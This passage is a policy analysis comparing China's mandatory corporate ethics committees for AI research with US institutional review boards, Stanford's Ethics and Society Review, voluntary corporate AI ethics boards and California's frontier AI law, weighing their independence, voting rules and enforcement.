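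Political and safety aims are likely to compete for time, because committees work to a deadline and some members will have other jobs. If members expect a political mistake to get the company into trouble sooner than a missed biological risk, they will probably spend more of the meeting on politics. The high-risk list encourages this, because it includes systems that can mobilise public opinion but not systems that can help with weapons. Filing could relieve some of the pressure, since a committee that knows the CAC will test a chatbot's answers on politics could leave that subject alone and examine the chatbot's answers about viruses.

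Transparency could conflict directly with the party-state's political priorities. The committee is supposed to consider whether the company reasonably discloses how its system works. A member who took this seriously might ask why the model changes the subject when someone mentions the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and whether users should be told. The company could hardly answer frankly in public, and the member would have little to gain by insisting.

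## How the committees compare with Western review boards and corporate AI ethics boards

Outside analysts have rarely compared the ethics committees with review bodies abroad. Geopolitechs comes closest, likening the continuing checks on AI projects to the regulation of medicines and medical research. The comparison with medicines is weak because the committee is part of the company it reviews. Medical research is a better match because American universities and hospitals also run their own review committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve much research on human subjects before it begins and often check it again at least once a year.

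Before committees became compulsory, Sheehan thought MOST's approach resembled that of UNESCO and the OECD, which had published AI principles and encouraged countries and companies to adopt them. The resemblance is weaker under the present rules.

Neither source compares the rules point by point. The comparison below does, based on the legal texts. It therefore covers what the boards must do, not how well they do it, and its conclusions don't come from any outside assessor.

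### IRBs and ethics committees on paper

IRBs work mainly under the Common Rule, a policy on human subjects that many US federal agencies share. The table compares the 2023 Measures and the 2026 AI Measures with the Common Rule's main provisions, as they appear in the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

| | IRB under the Common Rule | Chinese ethics committee |
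|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates | Research on people, their data or laboratory animals, and other research that may pose ethical risks, for example to health or public order |
| Minimum size | Five | Seven |
| Outside members | At least one | Required, but with no minimum number |
| Vote to approve | Majority of those present | Two-thirds of those present |
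| Power to stop a project | If researchers break the IRB's conditions or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm | "When necessary" |
| Government oversight | Written assurances, inspection of records, loss of federal funding | Registration, annual reports, expert re-examination of listed projects, penalties under other laws |

The biggest difference is what triggers review. An American company that trains a chatbot with its own money generally doesn't need IRB review under the Common Rule. Even with a federal grant, it would need review only if the research involved human subjects, meaning living people whom the researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. China's review requirement doesn't depend on who funds the project, and it can apply to projects that don't involve any research subjects.

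The Chinese voting rule is stricter. The smallest possible IRB can approve a study with two votes when three of its five members meet, while a Chinese committee needs at least four votes. The higher threshold favours caution with new projects, because a deadlocked committee can't approve them, but it may have the opposite effect once a project is running. If the two-thirds rule also covers suspensions, which seems likely because it applies to review decisions in general, two members out of five could block the suspension of a risky project.

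Both IRBs and the Chinese committees can block a project that management wants. Under the Common Rule, an institution's officials can reject research that the IRB has approved, but they can't approve research that it hasn't. The Chinese rules have no equivalent sentence, but in CSET's translation the 2023 Measures list starting research without approval and obstructing a review among the violations, which should have much the same effect. An IRB must also promptly report a suspension to the government, while the Chinese rules contain no such duty for ordinary projects.

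The US government enforces the Common Rule mainly through funding. An institution must certify that an IRB has approved a study before the federally supported work begins. If the institution seriously breaks the rules, the funding agency can end its support and count the failure against later applications. Agencies also assess the risks to human subjects in the proposals they receive. China's expert re-examination is broader in that it also applies to private projects. But the 2023 Measures expressly leave it to the company's own committee to decide first whether a project is on the high-risk list.

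### Harm to people outside the study

The Common Rule also limits what an IRB may weigh. Under HHS's text, an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained", such as effects on public policy. An IRB reviewing a study of how chatbots persuade voters would therefore consider the volunteers' consent and privacy, but not the chance that a campaign might later use the findings to mislead millions of people.

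Many IRBs give some consideration to people other than their research subjects. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommends that IRBs try to minimise risks to anyone the research endangers. This would cover a pedestrian near an experimental driverless car, but it would help much less with harm that arises years later, when someone else applies the results.

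China's rules instead have the committee weigh wider risks, including those to public order and sustainable development, against a project's benefits. On paper this suits AI much better, since a model can harm people who never took part in its development. The wider scope also has a political drawback. IRBs have no mandate to protect public order, but if CSET is right that Chinese committees must protect the Party-led social order, they have grounds to refuse projects that fall outside any IRB's remit.

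Some Western researchers have tried to fill the gap in the IRB system without changing the law. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposed a dedicated body for AI research, and Stanford University set one up.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein, Levi and colleagues set up a review panel at Stanford because most AI research fell outside the remit of the institutional review board. They describe it in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021). Researchers who apply for certain grants must submit a short statement of how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. After the funder picks the proposals it wants to support, the panel, made up of academics from fields such as computer science, history and philosophy, reviews the statements and can ask for changes. The funder releases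 the money only after the researchers have completed this process.

According to the web page of Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange between the panel and researchers takes one to two weeks. The panel mainly advises. It points out risks the researchers have missed and suggests people to consult and ways to reduce harm. It can recommend against a project, but rarely does.

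In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent comments back at least once on all the large proposals and 29 percent of the smaller ones. In a survey afterwards, 58 percent of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 58 percent figure runs from 37 to 77 percent, which implies only about 26 responses. The survey also measured researchers' opinions of the process, so it doesn't show whether the review made projects safer.

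Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, told the National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funding, by November 2024. Bias was the most common risk, found in 80 percent of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse at 61 percent. The second figure suggests that misuse is a routine problem in AI research, which makes the Chinese ministries' decision to drop it from the required risk assessment look worse.

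One Stanford case closely resembles the drug-design model that a Chinese committee might struggle with. Researchers wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, they realised that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons. They offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor its use, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and asked the panel for help. The panel's staff then began work on a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

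China can learn mainly from Stanford's review method. Stanford asks researchers on a form about harm to society and gives them examples, so they may spot a problem before a reviewer does. A Chinese committee could do the same, since the 2023 Measures let it write its company's risk-assessment method and require it to advise researchers. But Stanford's panel has an easier job than a company's committee, because it reviews academics who want a grant rather than a product its employer's profits depend on. Stanford HAI also warns that this kind of review takes extra time and expertise.

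### Boards that companies choose to have

Unlike an IRB, a corporate AI ethics board is usually voluntary. In 2019, Google announced an eight-member external advisory council and planned to hold four meetings a year and publish a summary of the discussions. Employees petitioned to remove two controversial members, and another member resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

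The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, lasted three years. Its eleven members held two official meetings a year. In June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine members resigned. Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. Later that year it created a new advisory council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

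*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses both cases in a study of the choices a company faces about a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. It describes a trade-off between internal and external boards. Members of an internal board can get information and understand the company more easily, but management can disband the board, and its members have less protection if they oppose something profitable. An external board is more independent, and a contract can make its decisions binding. Schuett et al. expected few companies to want one for these reasons.

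Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, was the only board found to have binding powers. Meta funds it several years in advance through a trust, so the company can't easily punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the next year's budget.

Leading Western developers have since relied more on directors and written safety policies than on ethics boards. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can halt a model's release, under commitments the company made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025. Anthropic set up a trust in 2023 whose trustees hold no shares in the company and can elect some of its directors. These arrangements began as company choices, but the law has started to constrain them. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it,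 even for models they use only internally.

California's law requires a company to plan for frontier AI risk but doesn't require an ethics committee, so the company can choose who does the work. China's rules specify the committee in detail but give it no test for frontier AI risk. A company that followed both sets of rules would probably be safer than one that followed either alone.

### Can a legal mandate replace independence?

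An ethics committee in a Chinese company is an internal board with the weaknesses that Schuett and colleagues describe, but its decisions are legally binding, which they thought very difficult or impossible to arrange for such a board. China made them binding by regulation, without any contract between the company and its committee.

If Axon had been a Chinese company and its drones had counted as sensitive AI research, it would have broken the rules by starting the research without its committee's approval. It also couldn't lawfully have abolished the committee for refusing, because it would still have been required to have one. This is a real improvement on Google's council, which had no legal protection.

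But a company can weaken a committee without abolishing it. It provides the committee's money and staff, and the rules don't stop it from choosing or removing members. It could also wait for a difficult member's term to expire and appoint someone more agreeable. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a board choose its own later members, and that nobody be able to remove a member over a substantive decision. The 2023 Measures contain neither safeguard, although they require companies to ensure that the committee works independently and members to step aside when they have a conflict of interest.

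Public protest is also harder for members of a Chinese committee. The Axon members could resign and explain why, and most were outsiders whose careers didn't depend on the company. Many members of a Chinese committee may be employees. The 2023 Measures forbid all members to disclose technical secrets or unpublished information from a review without permission, so even an outsider would have to be vague about the reasons for leaving. A member could still report a violation to the authorities, which may work if the company has skipped a review but is less useful if the committee has properly reviewed and approved something reckless.

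The committees' seemingly most serious flaw, the lack of a minimum share of outsiders, looks smaller in comparison with IRBs. An IRB needs only one member from outside the institution, who can easily be outvoted and doesn't have to be present for the board to approve a study. American law doesn't guarantee an IRB's survival either. The Food and Drug Administration's parallel rules, in the online eCFR edition of US federal regulations, let an IRB disband if it reports the decision within 30 days. The law still requires approval, so the institution must find another IRB before it can start new research that needs one.

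If IRBs restrain researchers despite having so few outside members, it is probably largely because universities could lose federal funding. A university that ignored its IRB to save one study could put the funding for many others at risk. A Chinese AI company has less to fear if, as seems likely, the penalties for skipping an ethics review are uncertain. It may also have much more to gain from a single project. A mandate can make up for some lack of independence, but only if companies would lose more by breaking it than by following it.

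The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme relied more directly on outsiders. Applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and at least two independent outside experts then screened the proposals that needed a full check, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. China's expert re-examination is similar but covers only listed projects. Extending it to every AI project would be slow and expensive. A cheaper reform would be to require that outsiders make up, say, a third of each committee and that every approval have at least one outsider's vote.

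Even an independent board can become a formality. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that for some researchers ethics review has become a "tick box" exercise to complete before the real work. They propose keeping review before research begins and adding another afterwards, because they think the first isn't enough. Bernstein and colleagues similarly warn that complex regulation can produce "ethical window dressing", and they see their own panel's freedom to change its methods as an advantage.

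This criticism applies fairly strongly to China, where a committee must assess six criteria, usually within 30 days, and write an annual report. The required follow-up checks partly address the criticism by Dawson and colleagues. But the committee that approved the project also carries out the checks, so it may be reluctant to find that it made a mistake.

Stanford's process is also compulsory for anyone who wants the grant, so compulsion alone doesn't turn review into box-ticking. What happens after the researcher submits the form matters more. Stanford's panel sends back questions about the particular project, and the researchers have to answer them in writing. A Chinese committee has the power to do the same, but it could also approve a project after checking only that there is a paragraph under each of the six headings. The company's annual report might look much the same either way.
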